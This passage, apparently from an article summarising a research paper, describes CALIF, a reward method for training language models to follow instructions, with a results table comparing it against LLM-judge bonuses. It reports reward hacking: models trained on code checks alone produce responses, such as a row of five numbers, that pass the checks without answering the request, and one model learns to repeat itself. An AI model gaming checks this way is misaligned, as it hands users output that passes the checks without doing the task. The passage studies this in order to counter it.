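The upper limit exists because very predictable text can be bad. When the researchers simply gave a larger bonus for higher probability, Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat itself. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

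CALIF kept quality at its original level but gave up more than half of the gain in requirements satisfied. Some of that lost gain was worthless because it came from responses like the row of five numbers. On three benchmarks graded with checklists, the models trained with CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the models trained on code alone did so in 14.

CALIF discourages responses that satisfy the checks without answering the request, but it does not change the judge's verdicts, so it does not correct for violations the judge missed. If a lenient judge passed an otherwise good answer with nine bullet points instead of the required ten, CALIF would still reward it.

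The paper does include one experiment with LLM judges in training. The reward again came from code, but the bonus went to responses whose quality a judge rated above its own average. The judge was either the model being trained or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: satisfied | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B: satisfied | Qwen3-4B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.78% | 5.23 | 43.33% | 4.95 |
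| The model itself as judge | 28.11% | 4.64 | 39.33% | 5.23 |
| Larger judge | 26.89% | 5.43 | 41.00% | 5.32 |

The larger judge's bonus led to the best quality ratings for both models, and CALIF satisfied the most requirements. The judges had an advantage on quality because they used the same prompt as the final rating. The quality figures, like He and colleagues' gains on AdvancedIF, also come from an LLM judge and aren't confirmed by human labels. Still, neither judge's bonus led to a drop in quality close to the collapse that code alone caused on average, so a judge that would be too lenient to check a list of requirements can apparently still tell a real answer from a row of numbers.
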